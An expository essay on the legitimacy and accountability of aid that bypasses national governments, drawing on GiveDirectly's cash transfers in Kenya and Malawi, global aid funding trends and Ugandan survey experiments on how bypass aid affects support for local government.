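# Legitimacy and accountability when global institutions bypass national states

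## What it means to route money or oversight around a government

State bypass means delivering money, services or oversight to people in a country without using its government for some or all of the work. Charities do this when they pay villagers directly, UN agencies when they hand out cash in territory whose rulers few other states recognise, and companies when they sign people up to a global scheme without going through their government. The practice is old in foreign aid, though phone payments have made it much easier. Some people now propose it on a far larger scale, with regular payments to individuals in every country from the profits of artificial intelligence, or oversight of AI companies by bodies that no state set up. Each case raises questions about what right the outside body has to act and who can hold it to account.

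Grace, a hypothetical widow, farms a small plot in southern Malawi. She has a basic phone with a mobile-money account tied to her SIM card, and she can withdraw cash from a shopkeeper who works as the phone company's agent.

Suppose a ministry pays a woman through her phone. Parliament approves a budget for poor households, officials write the rules on who counts as poor, and a district official visits her house and puts her on a list. The ministry sends the list to the phone company, which delivers the payment. If the official leaves her off the list, she can complain to the district welfare office, then to her member of parliament or a court, and she can vote at the next election.

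Suppose a foreign charity pays her instead. Strangers donate through a website, managers in a distant office pick her district, and local field workers enrol her at home. They send their list to the same phone company, and the same shopkeeper hands her the cash. If they leave her off, she can ring the charity's number. The person who answers works under a manager, a board and the donors, and the recipient has no vote over any of them.

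At the shop counter the two payments look alike. They differ in who made the decisions and in where Grace can take a grievance.

### Four functions, and who performs them

Every payment scheme needs someone to fund it, choose whom it covers, deliver the money, and hear complaints. A government can do all, some, or none of this, so bypass is a matter of degree.

| Type of scheme | Funding | Choosing recipients | Delivery | Hearing complaints |
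|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age pension paid from taxes | Government | Government | Government | Government |
| Ministry programme on donor money | Outside body | Government | Government | Government |
| Ministry programme with a charity as partner | Shared | Shared | Government | Government |
| UN agency working from a ministry's list | Outside body | Government | Outside body | Shared |
| Charity paying villagers directly | Outside body | Outside body | Outside body | Outside body |

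Malawi has schemes near both ends of this range. Foreign donors have historically paid for up to 95 percent of its national cash programme for the very poor, according to the Center for Global Development's *No One Is Stepping In for People in the Poorest Places*, co-written by the head of the charity GiveDirectly. In one district, Chiradzulu, GiveDirectly is itself sending an average of $670 each to 185,000 adults. The national programme looks like an ordinary government scheme as long as donors keep funding it. Aid has now fallen, and the government plans to cut coverage, which will affect tens of thousands of families. Ministers will make that decision, but the loss of donor money leaves them little choice.

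Researchers who count aid use a blunter test. The political scientist Dietrich, in *Bypass or Engage?*, classes aid as bypass when it "does not engage government authorities at all". This test works for adding up budgets but less well for judging a particular scheme, because a programme can take its recipient list from a ministry and still give the ministry no part in hearing complaints.

The grid also applies to oversight. Someone pays for inspections, someone decides which firms to inspect, someone inspects them, and someone hears objections from the firms or the public.

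The table has no column for government permission because permission is not one of the four functions. A government may approve a scheme in which it does nothing, or object to one that relies on its own records. Even when outside bodies perform all four functions, the state still plays a part, because public regulators license phone companies and police patrol the roads to the village. The government can also usually stop the payments.

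### Legitimacy and accountability

Legitimacy has two senses, which arguments about aid often confuse. In the normative sense, a body is legitimate if it has the right to do what it does. In the sociological sense, which goes back to Max Weber, it is legitimate if people believe it has that right. A survey can settle only the sociological question, since people may trust a body that has no right to decide for them, or reject one that does. Good results don't settle the normative question either. If a charity chooses well which half of a village to pay, the villagers may still reasonably ask who gave it the right to choose.

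Accountability is a relation between a body and someone it must answer to. Under a widely used definition from the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, the body must explain its conduct, the other party can judge that conduct, and the body may face consequences. A hotline that logs calls but changes nothing meets at most the first of these conditions.

An aid agency may be accountable to three parties. It answers upward to its donors, and here all three parts of accountability are usually present. The donor reads the accounts, commissions an evaluation and can end the grant. Dietrich says the charities and contractors that donors hire "remain accountable to the donors". The agency also answers outward to the host state, whose sanctions can be severe. Holloway (2025) notes in *Make aid go further*, a brief that urges agencies to give cash first, that governments have the authority to approve projects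 within their borders. They can therefore also refuse projects.

Aid agencies are least accountable to the people they serve. In *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview*, its yearly plan, the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA) promises to check whether aid matches what people say they want and to correct course "within available resources". In Sudan, communities' preferences informed the 2026 plan. This gives people a voice but no way to penalise an agency that ignores them, and most cannot switch to another. CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* uses data from more than 200 aid organisations to examine whether accountability to people in crisis survives financial strain.

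James Darcy, an independent evaluator, reviewed a decade of evaluations of large emergency responses. In a talk recorded in UN Transcripts' *Evidence in an Era of Change* (2026), he remarked that much of that material concerns how agencies negotiate the space that host authorities and donors allow them. His description includes the two parties that can impose consequences on agencies but not the recipients of aid.

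Governments are not automatically better. Malawians voted out their president in September 2025 after a campaign dominated by economic frustration, and no charity's beneficiaries can do anything comparable. But an election is a poor way to help one widow whom an official left off a list. She needs a way to complain and have the mistake corrected, which a well-run charity might offer faster than a district office. Elections have more influence over whether the scheme exists, whom it favours and how much it pays.

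A signed agreement with a ministry gives the government's consent, but it carries the people's authority only to the extent that the government represents them. Where rulers seized power by force, their signature grants access to a village but may be no evidence of what the villagers want. Sometimes people gladly take money that their rulers would rather they did not have. The government may then act against the scheme because it operates beyond state control, a reaction known as sovereignty backlash.

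Signing up for payments is weak evidence of consent, because someone short of food will take money from almost anybody. Grace's agreement also does not cover her neighbours, who have to live with any effect the payments have on prices and local tensions. The evidence on prices is fairly reassuring. In Khongoni, also in Malawi, GiveDirectly's $52 million came to roughly a year of local output, and prices rose by less than 1 percent, according to the Center for Global Development article. Tensions are harder to measure.

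### Why donors go around governments

Donors usually bypass a government because they fear corruption or, more broadly, that aid will not get through. Dietrich argues that donors who trusted the recipient government would pay it, since that strengthens ties between the two countries and lasting development needs a capable state. But when governance ratings and field reports suggest that officials will pocket the money or fail to spend it, donors hire others to deliver the aid. In 2008 more than 60 percent of aid to Haiti bypassed the central government, compared with 15 percent in Tanzania, whose institutions were stronger. Dietrich's statistical tests on project-level aid records support this pattern more generally.

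Dietrich argues that bypass would make little sense if donors gave aid mainly to buy political concessions, as a rival school holds, because it takes money away from the ministers whose favours the donors want.

The recipient's failings don't fully explain why donors bypass a government, though. *Why donors bypass recipient states, and why they shouldn't* (Bizhan, 2016) describes a later study in which Dietrich compared 23 donor countries. Donors with a market-minded approach to public services, such as the United States, Britain and Australia, were more likely to bypass badly governed states than Japan, South Korea, France and Germany were. The United States may therefore bypass a ministry that Japan would work with.

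Bypassing a recipient government is also a way for donor governments to answer to their own voters. *After Kabul* (Oh, Morini and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys of Germans from 2021, the year the Taliban retook Afghanistan. Most respondents opposed aid to the country, but support rose when the researchers offered the option of sending it through non-governmental organisations, especially among people who worried about corruption.

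Speed is another reason to bypass a government, since UN agencies can mount an emergency operation quickly and a weak ministry often can't. But much of the evidence compares cash with goods. Holloway cites a conservative estimate that well-run cash aid is at least 25 percent more efficient than aid in kind, and notes that it moves faster and needs no warehouses. These advantages of cash aren't reasons to bypass a government, because a ministry with a working payment system can also send money to phones.

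Donors refuse to fund some governments at all. One older way to reduce waste was to concentrate aid on well-governed countries, which left people under the worst rulers with very little. A British official told Dietrich that this amounted to leaving "the Sudans and Afghanistans behind". The case for bypass is hard to rebut in such countries, because a donor that won't fund the regime must either go around it or leave.

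The standard objection is that bypassing a state weakens it. Bizhan describes how outside agencies build a second public sector that draws money and staff away from the official one, and how parliament loses the right to oversee projects outside its budget. Less of the money also stays in the country. The World Bank estimated that in Afghanistan, 10 to 25 percent of bypass aid was spent on local goods and services, compared with 70 to 95 percent of aid that passed through the government's own systems. Others worry about the effect on the fiscal contract, in which citizens pay taxes in return for services and hold rulers to account because they pay.

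Donors choose bypass where states are already weak, so finding feeble ministries in countries full of charities does not show which caused which. The point about local spending is also much weaker for cash aid, which recipients mostly spend nearby. Holloway reports projections of between $2.00 and $2.80 in economic activity for each dollar given. But parliaments lose oversight of cash as fully as they do of other aid that bypasses the state.

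Cash aid may even make the problem worse because it makes governments easier to bypass. Darcy observed that services depend on existing state capacity, because nobody can deliver them "from a standing start", whereas cash depends on markets. A charity running clinics will soon need the health ministry, while one sending money needs working shops and a phone network.

### How much money is involved

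Humanitarian cash is cash or vouchers that agencies give in a crisis in place of food or goods. OCHA's *Cash in humanitarian action* reports that it peaked at about $10 billion in 2022, partly because of the war in Ukraine, and fell to just over $9 billion in 2023. Devex's *What is the future for cash transfers?* puts its share of humanitarian spending in 2022 at about 23 percent. Development Initiatives, a research group, counted only the transfers themselves and arrived at around $8 billion in both 2022 and 2023.

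Humanitarian cash began to fall well before Washington's cuts. Cash Hub's *Dignity in Action* (2025), a Red Cross and Red Crescent review, reports a global fall of 7 percent in 2023 and a further 15 percent in 2024, which would leave a little under $8 billion from a $10 billion peak. OCHA records another fall in 2025. Juliette Parker, who directs the evaluation network ALNAP, told the same UN meeting as Darcy that cash funding was back to its 2021 level. It had shrunk less than other kinds of aid and still made up around 20 percent of the total, as it had since the start of the decade. That total fell from $47 billion in 2023 to $33 billion in 2025, so humanitarian cash is probably now between $6 billion and $7 billion a year.

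The United States did most to shrink that budget in 2025. Preliminary figures from the OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics, show that total aid from its main donor group fell by 23.1 percent that year. American aid fell by 56.9 percent, the largest cut in volume by any donor on record, and this cut accounted for three-quarters of the drop. The group's humanitarian aid fell by 35.8 percent to $15.5 billion. A wider measure that includes the Gulf states, some of which gave more, shows a smaller fall of 20 percent, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026), a European Commission summary of ALNAP's annual study. The OECD projects that total aid will fall by a further 5.8 percent in 2026.

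The cuts left recipients with smaller payments or none. A monthly cash programme for refugees in Egypt reached fewer people and paid them 11 percent less, according to OCHA's *Under fire and under pressure*. The refugees could not vote in the countries that set the budgets.

The share of aid that bypasses governments depends heavily on the kind of aid. In the most fragile countries, 81 percent of humanitarian aid in 2023 went through UN and other multilateral agencies or non-governmental organisations, according to the OECD's *The state of responses to crises and fragility*. For development and peacebuilding aid, 73 percent went through other channels, but much of that was not money for the recipient governments, since those channels include donors' own agencies and contractors. The main donor group sent about $4.7 billion through national governments in these countries, less than a tenth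 of what it spent there. Ukraine was an exception among large recipients, with half of its aid in 2023 going through its own government.

A Center for Global Development analysis found that governments in developing countries carry out 20 percent of the aid that major donors give directly, but 66 percent of the aid paid for by donors' core funding to multilateral bodies such as the World Bank. Together, these figures imply that recipient governments carry out a little over a third of the total.

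That share may now be rising. In 2025 donors cut their core contributions to the UN by 27 percent while giving more to the World Bank and the regional development banks, which lend largely to governments. The United States has long been among the donors that most favoured their own contractors and charities. But in December 2025 it signed a $1.6 billion health agreement with Kenya's government and said it intended to sign dozens more with other countries, as Devex's *Money Matters* (2025) reported. Emergency aid shows less sign of this shift. Multilateral organisations received half of all direct humanitarian funding in 2025, and in 2026 the United States put large sums into funds that the UN manages.

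## GiveDirectly in Kenya, where a charity pays villagers directly

The American charity GiveDirectly developed its method in western Kenya, where it has paid villagers since 2011. The government plays no part in any of the four functions, from funding to hearing complaints. GiveDirectly has also let economists assign its payments to villages at random, so Kenya provides unusually good evidence on how a large sum of outside money affects a place, including its politics.

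### From the first visit to the last phone call

According to GiveWell, which assesses charities for donors, GiveDirectly first chooses a poor region based on poverty figures, population density, security and the presence of other charities. It then picks villages mainly by poverty and location. It has estimated village poverty from census data, so it relies on official population counts even though it bypasses the government.

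Next, GiveDirectly seeks permission. Staff may have to talk to officials at every level from the capital to the village, and they get a signed agreement or a letter of approval. They then call the whole village to a meeting, known in Kenya as a baraza, where they explain the scheme, take questions and tell people that GiveDirectly belongs to no political party or government agency. They keep the eligibility test secret so that nobody can pretend to be poorer than they are.

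*Essays on Field Experiments in Development Economics* (Walker, 2017) describes the next steps in Siaya, a rural county on Lake Victoria. A census team visited every home and noted what it was built of. GiveDirectly then treated a grass-thatched roof as the sign of poverty, and about a third of households qualified. A second team visited those households, checked their eligibility again, and told them how much they would get, when they would get it, and that they could spend it as they liked. The team also left a brochure of possible uses. A third team later returned to confirm that each household was eligible.

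GiveDirectly used separate teams to make it harder for households or field workers to cheat. Staff also asked families whether anyone had demanded a bribe. The charity dropped the third visit in 2017 to save money and now relies more on audits. Such checks can fail, as they did in eastern Congo in 2022, when the charity's own staff stole from recipients.

Households in Siaya received 87,000 shillings, then about $1,000, through M-Pesa, Kenya's main mobile-money service. GiveDirectly first sent 7,000 shillings to test the connection, then 40,000 two months later and another 40,000 six months after that. The total was about three-quarters of a recipient household's annual spending. A family without a phone could buy one from the charity out of the transfer, or put a registered SIM card into a shopkeeper's phone to withdraw the cash.

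After sending money, GiveDirectly's staff phoned recipients to ask whether it had arrived and whether it had caused trouble. In 2016 the charity began to hold back each instalment until staff had contacted the recipient. If they learned that the money had started a quarrel at home, they sometimes delayed payment until the family had settled it. This gives a private charity considerable influence over a marriage, and a recipient who disagrees with the delay can appeal only to the charity itself.

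GiveWell published results from follow-up surveys in 2014 and 2015. In Kenya, 5.9 percent of answers reported a complaint, 2.6 percent a theft and 0.2 percent a bribe. These figures are low, but GiveDirectly collected them itself, and someone waiting for a second payment has a reason not to report problems.

The Kenyan state regulates the phone company and issues the ID card that a person needs to open an M-Pesa account. Its officials can also withdraw GiveDirectly's permission to operate, as Uganda's government did in 2020.

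### Incomes and infant deaths

The largest Kenyan trial covered 653 villages in Siaya. Researchers randomly chose which villages GiveDirectly would pay, and more than 10,500 poor households received $1,000. About a year and a half later, Walker found that recipients' homes and possessions were worth around 40 percent more than those of similar families in unpaid villages. Recipients also consumed 12 percent more, and they did not work less or spend more on alcohol and the like.

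Egger, Killeen and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, collected records of more than 100,000 births and found that the payments reduced deaths before the age of one by 48 percent. Hospital births rose by 45 percent. The gains were greatest among families who lived near a clinic with a physician and received the money around the time of a birth. Death rates largely returned to their old level once the payments ended. Much of the benefit thus came from helping women reach medical care that already existed. Cash can bypass a health ministry, but it would probably have saved fewer infants in a district without doctors.

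Neighbours gained as well, because recipients spent much of the money locally. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026) reports the Oxford economist Dennis Egger's estimate that each dollar produced about $2.50 of local economic activity over the next 30 months. The Kenyan estimate goes back to *General equilibrium effects of cash transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2020). Paul Niehaus, a co-author of that paper, also co-founded GiveDirectly. Random assignment limits how much his interest could bias the result, but that interest is still a good reason to want the finding repeated elsewhere.

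### Votes, favours and village taxes

In theory, cash transfers could make recipients more or less engaged in politics. J-PAL's *Unconditional Cash Transfers and Civic Engagement in Kenya* explains that people with more money may have more time for public affairs and less need to trade their political support for gifts. They may also deal with the state less and lose interest in it. Politicians may try to take credit for a charity's payments.

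Orkin and Walker (2018) tested this in *Cash Transfers and Community Participation in Public Affairs*. When a government pays people, researchers struggle to separate the effect of having more money from the effect of seeing the state do something well. Money from a charity should isolate the first effect, provided people know who sent it. GiveDirectly's staff stressed at village meetings that the money came from an independent organisation.

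The study pools two existing trials. One covered about 650 villages in northern Siaya, where GiveDirectly made payments in 2014 and 2015. The other covered about 410 villages in southern Siaya and neighbouring Homa Bay, with payments from November 2016 to June 2017, just before the general election that August. Published counts of the combined sample range from 1,030 to 1,111 villages. The trial's registry entry lists 545 villages that received cash and 552 that did not. About 40 percent of households in the area were poor enough to qualify.

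After the payments, interviewers surveyed 10,084 households, 1,095 village elders, 113 assistant chiefs (who each represent several villages) and 72 candidates for the county assembly (the lowest elected office). Assembly members allocate a local development fund and must hold public meetings before doing so.

According to preliminary results in a University of Oxford summary, the cash did not change voter turnout. Polling-station records showed no more voting in places that had received more money, and the study found only mild evidence of any effect on formal politics.

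Recipients had fewer private dealings with politicians. They asked politicians for less personal help, received fewer offers for their votes and went to fewer rallies, where organisers hand out small payments. Their better-off neighbours, who did not qualify for the cash, had more such dealings than similar households in villages without the programme. Politicians may have moved their favours to people who still wanted them, or the neighbours may have sought favours after seeing others receive $1,000. Either way, the cash may have shifted vote-buying from one group of villagers to another without reducing it much.

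Group fundraising also grew in villages that received cash. People there more often held harambees, the public collections that Kenyans use to pay for school fees, funerals, hospital bills and the care of orphans, and they raised more in total. Orkin and Walker take this as a sign that recipients stopped begging politicians for small favours and turned to more productive collective effort. They may be right, but these collections pay for things that citizens elsewhere expect from a government, so a village can raise more this way without becoming any better at holding its rulers to account.

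These findings are provisional. The summary mostly gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and the team measured many outcomes, some of which would differ by chance. J-PAL lists the results as forthcoming, and the registry entry, last updated in December 2022, lists no final paper.

Kenyan villages receive no set funding from the central government, so local leaders raise contributions for wells, schools and other shared needs, and enforce them through social pressure. Walker (2018), in *Informal Taxation Responses to Cash Transfers*, found that more than 40 percent of households had paid such a contribution in the past year, twice the share that had paid any direct formal tax. Households gave 2.5 percent of their income on average, and poorer households gave a larger share.

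In villages without GiveDirectly's money, households whose incomes rose also paid more in informal taxes. If leaders had taxed the charity's cash like other income, recipients would have paid about 165 shillings extra. They paid 14 shillings extra, which Walker could not distinguish statistically from zero. The leaders knew about the payments, so he concludes that they chose not to tax the money given to poor families.

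Spending on public works did not rise either. The average village received around $30,000. If residents had contributed at the usual rate, they would have raised about $545, close to the $600 needed to protect a spring. In this area, 45 percent of households drew their water mainly from unprotected sources. Recipients did pay the county slightly more, mostly in fees for market stalls. Village and official taxes together took less than 1 percent of the money.

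This should reassure anyone who feared that village leaders would skim the cash. It is less comforting for those who care about the fiscal contract, because transfers worth a large part of the village's annual income added almost nothing to public revenue. Walker found some sign that leaders respond more to lasting changes in income than to temporary ones, so annual payments might have had a different effect.

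In his dissertation, which used only the first of the two trials, he also found that recipients paid no more than before into informal social insurance. This fits poorly with the growth in harambees. Until Orkin and Walker publish in full, the fundraising result deserves less weight than the tax result.

### Why almost half of Homa Bay refused

GiveDirectly moved into Homa Bay in July 2015. More than 95 percent of households in Siaya had accepted its offer, but in Homa Bay and nearby areas about 45 percent turned down a sum worth roughly a year's pay.

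The anthropologist Mario Schmidt, who had done fieldwork for years around Kaleko, a market town in the county, went back to ask why people had refused GiveDirectly's money. *The gift of free money* (Schmidt 2022) draws on his interviews with recipients, people who had refused, people who had not qualified and three former field officers. Many suspected that the money came with a condition they had not yet been told. They spoke of blood money, for which the giver would later demand the life of a relative. Some said that the phones were a direct line to the devil, or that a Norwegian cult was abducting children to Scandinavia. Some recipients thought the saying "You live well, but you live short" was GiveDirectly's own motto. Some people threw their phones away.

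Schmidt traces these stories to how people in Kaleko were used to getting money, rather than to simple ignorance. They earned it, received it from relatives or took it from politicians who wanted their votes. GiveDirectly offered a very large sum, didn't name the person behind it and asked for nothing back, so villagers came up with their own explanations of who was giving the money and what they would owe. One man refused for a simpler reason, saying that his father and his church had taught him never to take anything for nothing.

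Schmidt heard that a local elected politician had tried to become the charity's public face in the area and take control of the money. When GiveDirectly turned her away, she spread rumours against it at funerals and in church. She was short of funds for her re-election campaign, which she lost, and the charity's $1,000 payments made her own gifts look small. Refusing to deal with politicians protects a charity's money from theft, but it also gives those politicians a reason to oppose the charity.

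Two politicians unknowingly helped GiveDirectly in Siaya. A rumour spread there that Barack Obama, whose father came from the county, had joined with the opposition leader Raila Odinga to send American money straight to their people, bypassing a national elite that many there accused of stealing elections. Field officers told Schmidt that the rumour made people more willing to accept the money, so their trust rested on a public figure who had nothing to do with the scheme.

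This is a problem for Orkin and Walker's design, because if some recipients thought that a beloved politician had arranged the money, the trial did not measure the effect of income alone. Staff could say at every baraza that GiveDirectly was independent, but recipients might not have believed them.

The payments also did not always reach people without conditions. Several chiefs in Siaya assumed that a charity which looked for thatched roofs must want iron ones, and told recipients that donors would come back only if they bought roofing sheets. One man who had planned to start a business built a house instead, because the chief was "on his neck". GiveDirectly had bypassed the state's budget, but the chiefs, as the state's local representatives, still influenced how people spent the cash.

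The charity's use of research made its decisions harder to follow. Thatched roofs were rare in Homa Bay, so GiveDirectly tried various other tests of poverty. Some villagers thought they had to do well in the survey to get paid. Schmidt met a mother of eight whom he calls Millicent Ouma. She said a field officer had told her the money would come soon. It never did, because she belonged to the comparison group of an experiment. She suspected the village elder of taking it. Neither the helpline nor the elder could give her redress, since nobody had made a mistake under the experiment's rules.

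The lack of a government to vouch for the giver may not explain why people refused the money. *Free money's ideological nature* (Lassak and Schmidt, 2023) compares Kaleko with a cash programme that Tanzania's government runs, with World Bank money, through officials and elected village volunteers. Reactions were strikingly similar in both countries. Some people welcomed the cash as a chance to get ahead, while others saw it as drawing them into a relationship with someone more powerful. Lassak and Schmidt attribute these reactions to the idea of free money itself, whoever hands it out.

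The similarity has limits. Most of the Tanzanians in the study thought they owed gratitude and sensible investment to their government, a patron they could identify, while many Kenyans feared that they owed a child to an unknown creditor. The basic Tanzanian payment was also smaller, at about $5 a month, so the comparison is not conclusive.

Experience elsewhere points the same way as the Tanzanian comparison. More than 96 percent of eligible people in both Uganda and Rwanda accepted GiveDirectly's money. In Homa Bay, GiveDirectly says, programmes for HIV, water and farming had also met resistance. The lack of a public guarantor therefore does not make people refuse, but it leaves them to work out for themselves who the giver is. An official's letter of approval does little to help if rumours or a hostile politician have already influenced them.

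In GiveDirectly's *Refusals in Kenya* (2016), its country director explained that people found it hard to believe a new organisation would hand over so much for nothing. The charity considered leaving, which would have been cheaper and better for staff morale. It stayed because leaving would have caused delays and extra costs for its partners in a large research project in the county, and because it feared the rumours would spread to places it had not yet reached. It set up an outreach team, went on the radio, recruited local opinion leaders and shared testimony from past recipients. Refusals fell from 80 percent to 20 percent in two months in parts of Nyando, but stayed at about 40 percent in Rachuonyo East.

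The suspicion lasted. GiveWell reports that in the first three months of 2017, 22 percent of Kenyan households refused even to take part in the census. Of the complaints that GiveDirectly received there, 68 percent were in a category for people who thought the programme was evil or the devil's work. Staff can trace a missing payment for a caller, but they can do much less for someone who wants the charity to leave.

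In *The Myth of Unconditionality in Development Aid*, an essay The Elephant published in 2020, Schmidt asked whether a body that nobody elected had any right to work where almost half the people had refused it. The question is fair, but the refusals also show that households could say no and that GiveDirectly accepted the answer, which is more choice than most governments give people about their policies. Had it left, the households that wanted the money would have lost a year's income because their neighbours disapproved. Its reason for staying is harder to defend, because researchers' schedules counted in the decision and those who objected had no comparable way to press their case.

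Schmidt proposes that donors stop calling such money a gift and treat it as a debt the rich world owes, so that recipients could claim it as a right. A clear reason for the payment might dispel the suspicion he met in Kaleko, though people would still have to believe whoever gave that reason.

Not all local politicians resented the charity. Gladys Wanga, then a member of parliament for Homa Bay, told the American broadcaster PBS that the government's own cash programmes could learn from GiveDirectly's transparency and its rule that anyone who meets the criteria gets paid.

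### Malawi in 2026

GiveDirectly is now running its largest programme in Malawi. Reports in September 2026 put it at $198 million, with about $700 each for as many as 230,000 adults in two districts. In the places that receive money, the total equals about 85 percent of a year's local output, according to GiveDirectly's *We know cash transfers improve lives. Can they transform entire economies?* (2026). In Kenya the charity had to judge who was poor, but it pays every adult in the chosen Malawian villages, which removes most of the argument about who deserves the money.

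Much now depends on chance instead. In Chiradzulu, one of the two districts, a computer randomly picked the villages for a trial. *The General Equilibrium Effects of Large Universal Cash Transfers in Malawi* (Egger, Henning and colleagues, 2026) sets out the trial's plan. If the computer put the village of Grace, the hypothetical widow, in the comparison group, she would get nothing under the trial, and no complaint could change that.

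In a chosen village, GiveDirectly staff first approach the chief and then hold a baraza, or public meeting. The next day they take a census, hand out phones and SIM cards to those who need them, and help people enrol by phone. The first payment was originally $50, with $500 to follow about two months later. The charity adjusts these amounts for inflation. Checks before payment cover only a tenth of eligible households.

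GiveDirectly says it works "in close partnership" with Malawi's government. The government's most important contribution is identification. SIM cards must match a national ID number, and a person without an ID cannot be paid, so staff from the National Registration Bureau travel with the charity to photograph and fingerprint people who have never had a card. Although the scheme leaves the government out of all four functions, it helps the government register its citizens. A national research committee also approved the trial, and the charity says it coordinates with the government on community engagement and other welfare programmes. None of these arrangements lets ministers decide who gets paid or how much.

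GiveDirectly's payments are far larger than the state's. Malawi's Social Cash Transfer Programme pays an average of $9 a month to very poor households with nobody able to work, so the $700 GiveDirectly gives one adult is worth more than six years of state payments. OpenPEA, an Oxford project, describes GiveDirectly's payments as running in parallel with public schemes that do not themselves form a coherent strategy. *Malawi cash transfers safety net struggle* (Mwale, 2026) reports a Malawian study which found that donors now set the terms and timetables of the state's cash programme.

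GiveDirectly's research agenda includes the question of what relationship large cash programmes should have with governments, which suggests that the charity has not settled on an answer. Villagers in Malawi do not automatically trust the charity. One village of about 70 households turned the money down before changing its mind.

The political effects of GiveDirectly's cash may soon be clearer in Malawi than in Kenya. Because Malawians were to vote on 16 September 2025, GiveDirectly enrolled people in the south of Chiradzulu district between March and August and left the north until October. Egger and his colleagues plan to use this split to study how the cash affected local politics, public services and the election.

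## Experiments on whether outside aid weakens support for the government

The Malawian trial will take time to produce results on politics, but for more than a decade researchers working elsewhere have tested the worry that people who get help from outsiders come to expect less of their own state and give it less in return. Most of the tests are survey experiments, in which interviewers tell randomly chosen people different facts about who paid for a project, then ask everyone the same questions about the government. A few researchers have instead followed people who received a service or a sum of money.

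### Two predictions about outside aid

The worry that outside aid weakens support for the government comes from fiscal contract theory, in which citizens pay taxes in return for services and a say over their rulers. *Closing the Broken Feedback Loop* (Parks, DiLorenzo and Aboagye, 2019) describes a cycle in which people comply more willingly when they think their government has a right to rule. The government then spends less on enforcement and can put more into services, which renews people's goodwill.

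Aid can break this circle in two places. A government that lives on donor money depends less on its taxpayers, so it can more easily ignore them. And people who pay nothing for a service have little influence over whoever provides it. Bypass adds a third problem, because citizens no longer see the state providing the service. Suppose a foreign charity drills a borehole near Grace, the hypothetical widow in Malawi. According to the theory, she will notice that her council did not drill it, think less of the council, and be less willing to pay its next market fee.

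Outside aid may not weaken support for the government. A villager might vote for her councillor because he lobbied a charity to choose her village. Parks and colleagues set out this view, in which citizens see a project as a sign of their leaders' skill in attracting it, or never expected the government to do more than help outside organisations work. Parks and colleagues also cite experiments in developing countries in which people generally favoured donor projects because they expected less corruption. *Who Controls Foreign Aid?* (2017) describes parallel experiments in which Uganda's members of parliament favoured government programmes over foreign aid, while ordinary Ugandans leaned the other way.

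Under the rival prediction, aid could leave support for the government intact and still damage accountability. If Grace credits a councillor who did nothing, the government gains support, but she becomes worse at telling good councillors from bad ones.

Fiscal contract theory assumes that people will act to monitor government spending more readily when the money comes from taxes, a premise that has held up badly. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, tested it with identical experiments on large representative samples in Ghana and Uganda. In the version published in 2019, they reported that oil and aid money produced demands for accountability equal to those produced by taxes. Citizens may feel that aid to their government belongs to them as much as their taxes do. But the finding concerns money the government holds, and bypass aid never reaches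 the government.

### Telling Ugandans who paid for the project

The most direct test of bypass is an experiment by Baldwin and Winters (2020), in *How Do Different Forms of Foreign Aid Affect Government Legitimacy?* They interviewed 2,446 adults in 18 Ugandan communities, each with a real water, school or health project nearby. Japan's embassy had given each project about $100,000, and a non-governmental organisation (NGO), school or clinic had run it. Nine in ten respondents rated their local project good or very good, and more than half came from a household that had used it.

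Few people knew who had funded and run the projects. Interviewers described the project to everyone and showed a photograph of the site, then asked who had paid for it and who had run it. About 27 percent thought the government had done both, and 19 percent said they did not know who had done either. Only 8 percent knew that a foreign donor had paid and an NGO had managed the work.

Interviewers gave extra facts to randomly chosen groups only after asking these questions. Those who learned about the donor saw a picture of the Japanese ambassador signing a grant, and those who learned about the manager saw the organisation's signboard.

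| Extra facts given | People | Arrangement a listener could infer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,092 | Whatever they already believed |
| Japan paid | 446 | A donor may have funded the government |
| An NGO ran it | 455 | The government may have hired an NGO |
| Both | 453 | Donor and NGO bypassed the government |

This design separates funding from delivery, two of the four functions that a bypass scheme can take over. Only the combination of foreign money and NGO delivery lowered people's ratings of their government's performance. Foreign funding of a government project had little effect on opinions. People became less willing to pay fees to the government or give to community funds only when they were told that an NGO was delivering the project. Their willingness to follow government instructions did not change.

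These results are partly consistent with the theory that outside aid weakens support for the government. Outside funding did little harm, but when an outside organisation did the work, the government lost some esteem and apparently some revenue. If that is right, a donor that trusts a ministry to deliver a project can fund it with little political harm to the state. This matters more now that the United States has closed its aid agency, USAID, and is paying governments directly. PDRI-DevLab (2026), a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, describes this shift as bypassing NGOs.

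The result on fees is less secure than the one on performance. A 2018 version of the study, *Bypass Aid and Perceptions of Local Government Performance and Legitimacy*, reports only limited effects on willingness to comply with the government, both in answers to questions and in a game where people could donate real money. It also reports that people gave more readily to a project once they knew it bypassed the government. Both versions can be true, since someone may give to the clinic and withhold money from the council. But they emphasize different findings from the same interviews, and only the fall in performance ratings appears in both.

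The result on obedience is even less informative. Willingness to comply was already very low, so news about a Japanese grant could hardly lower it further. The experiment cannot show how bypassing the government would affect obedience where most people obey it.

### Which politicians lose credit

When a government's ratings fall, people may only be correcting a mistake about how much credit it deserved. Baldwin and Winters (2023), in *Foreign Aid and Political Support*, went back to the same 18 communities and interviewed project managers to find out which politicians deserved credit. In most cases the elected chairperson of the subcounty, a local executive, had helped with paperwork, sat on an oversight committee and rallied residents. District councillors and members of parliament did less, though four of the ten members of parliament the managers were asked about had lobbied for the project.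 Politicians of all kinds were less involved in northern Uganda, where a long civil war had weakened local government.

The researchers scored each office's capacity to oversee aid from 0 to 2, with one point if the office was subcounty chairperson and another if it was outside the north. Interviewers asked people whether particular politicians had helped make the project a success, and how likely they were to vote for those politicians.

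For politicians with a score of 0, meaning northern councillors and members of parliament, learning the full facts cut the share of people who gave them credit by 12 percentage points, from about 42 percent. Each extra point in the score reduced that loss by about 7 percentage points, so it was about 5 points for offices in the middle and disappeared for chairpersons outside the north. Voting intentions followed the same pattern more weakly. They fell by 0.15 on a four-point scale for the weakest offices, but the average change across all offices was almost zero.

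Baldwin and Winters conclude that voters have a realistic idea of what each politician could have done. If they are right, disclosure looks healthy, because villagers withdraw credit mainly from politicians who had not earned it. But Baldwin and Winters use region and type of office as proxies for capacity, and northern Ugandans may have had other reasons to think worse of their representatives. They also chose only successful projects, so the experiment cannot show whom people blame when an NGO's well runs dry.

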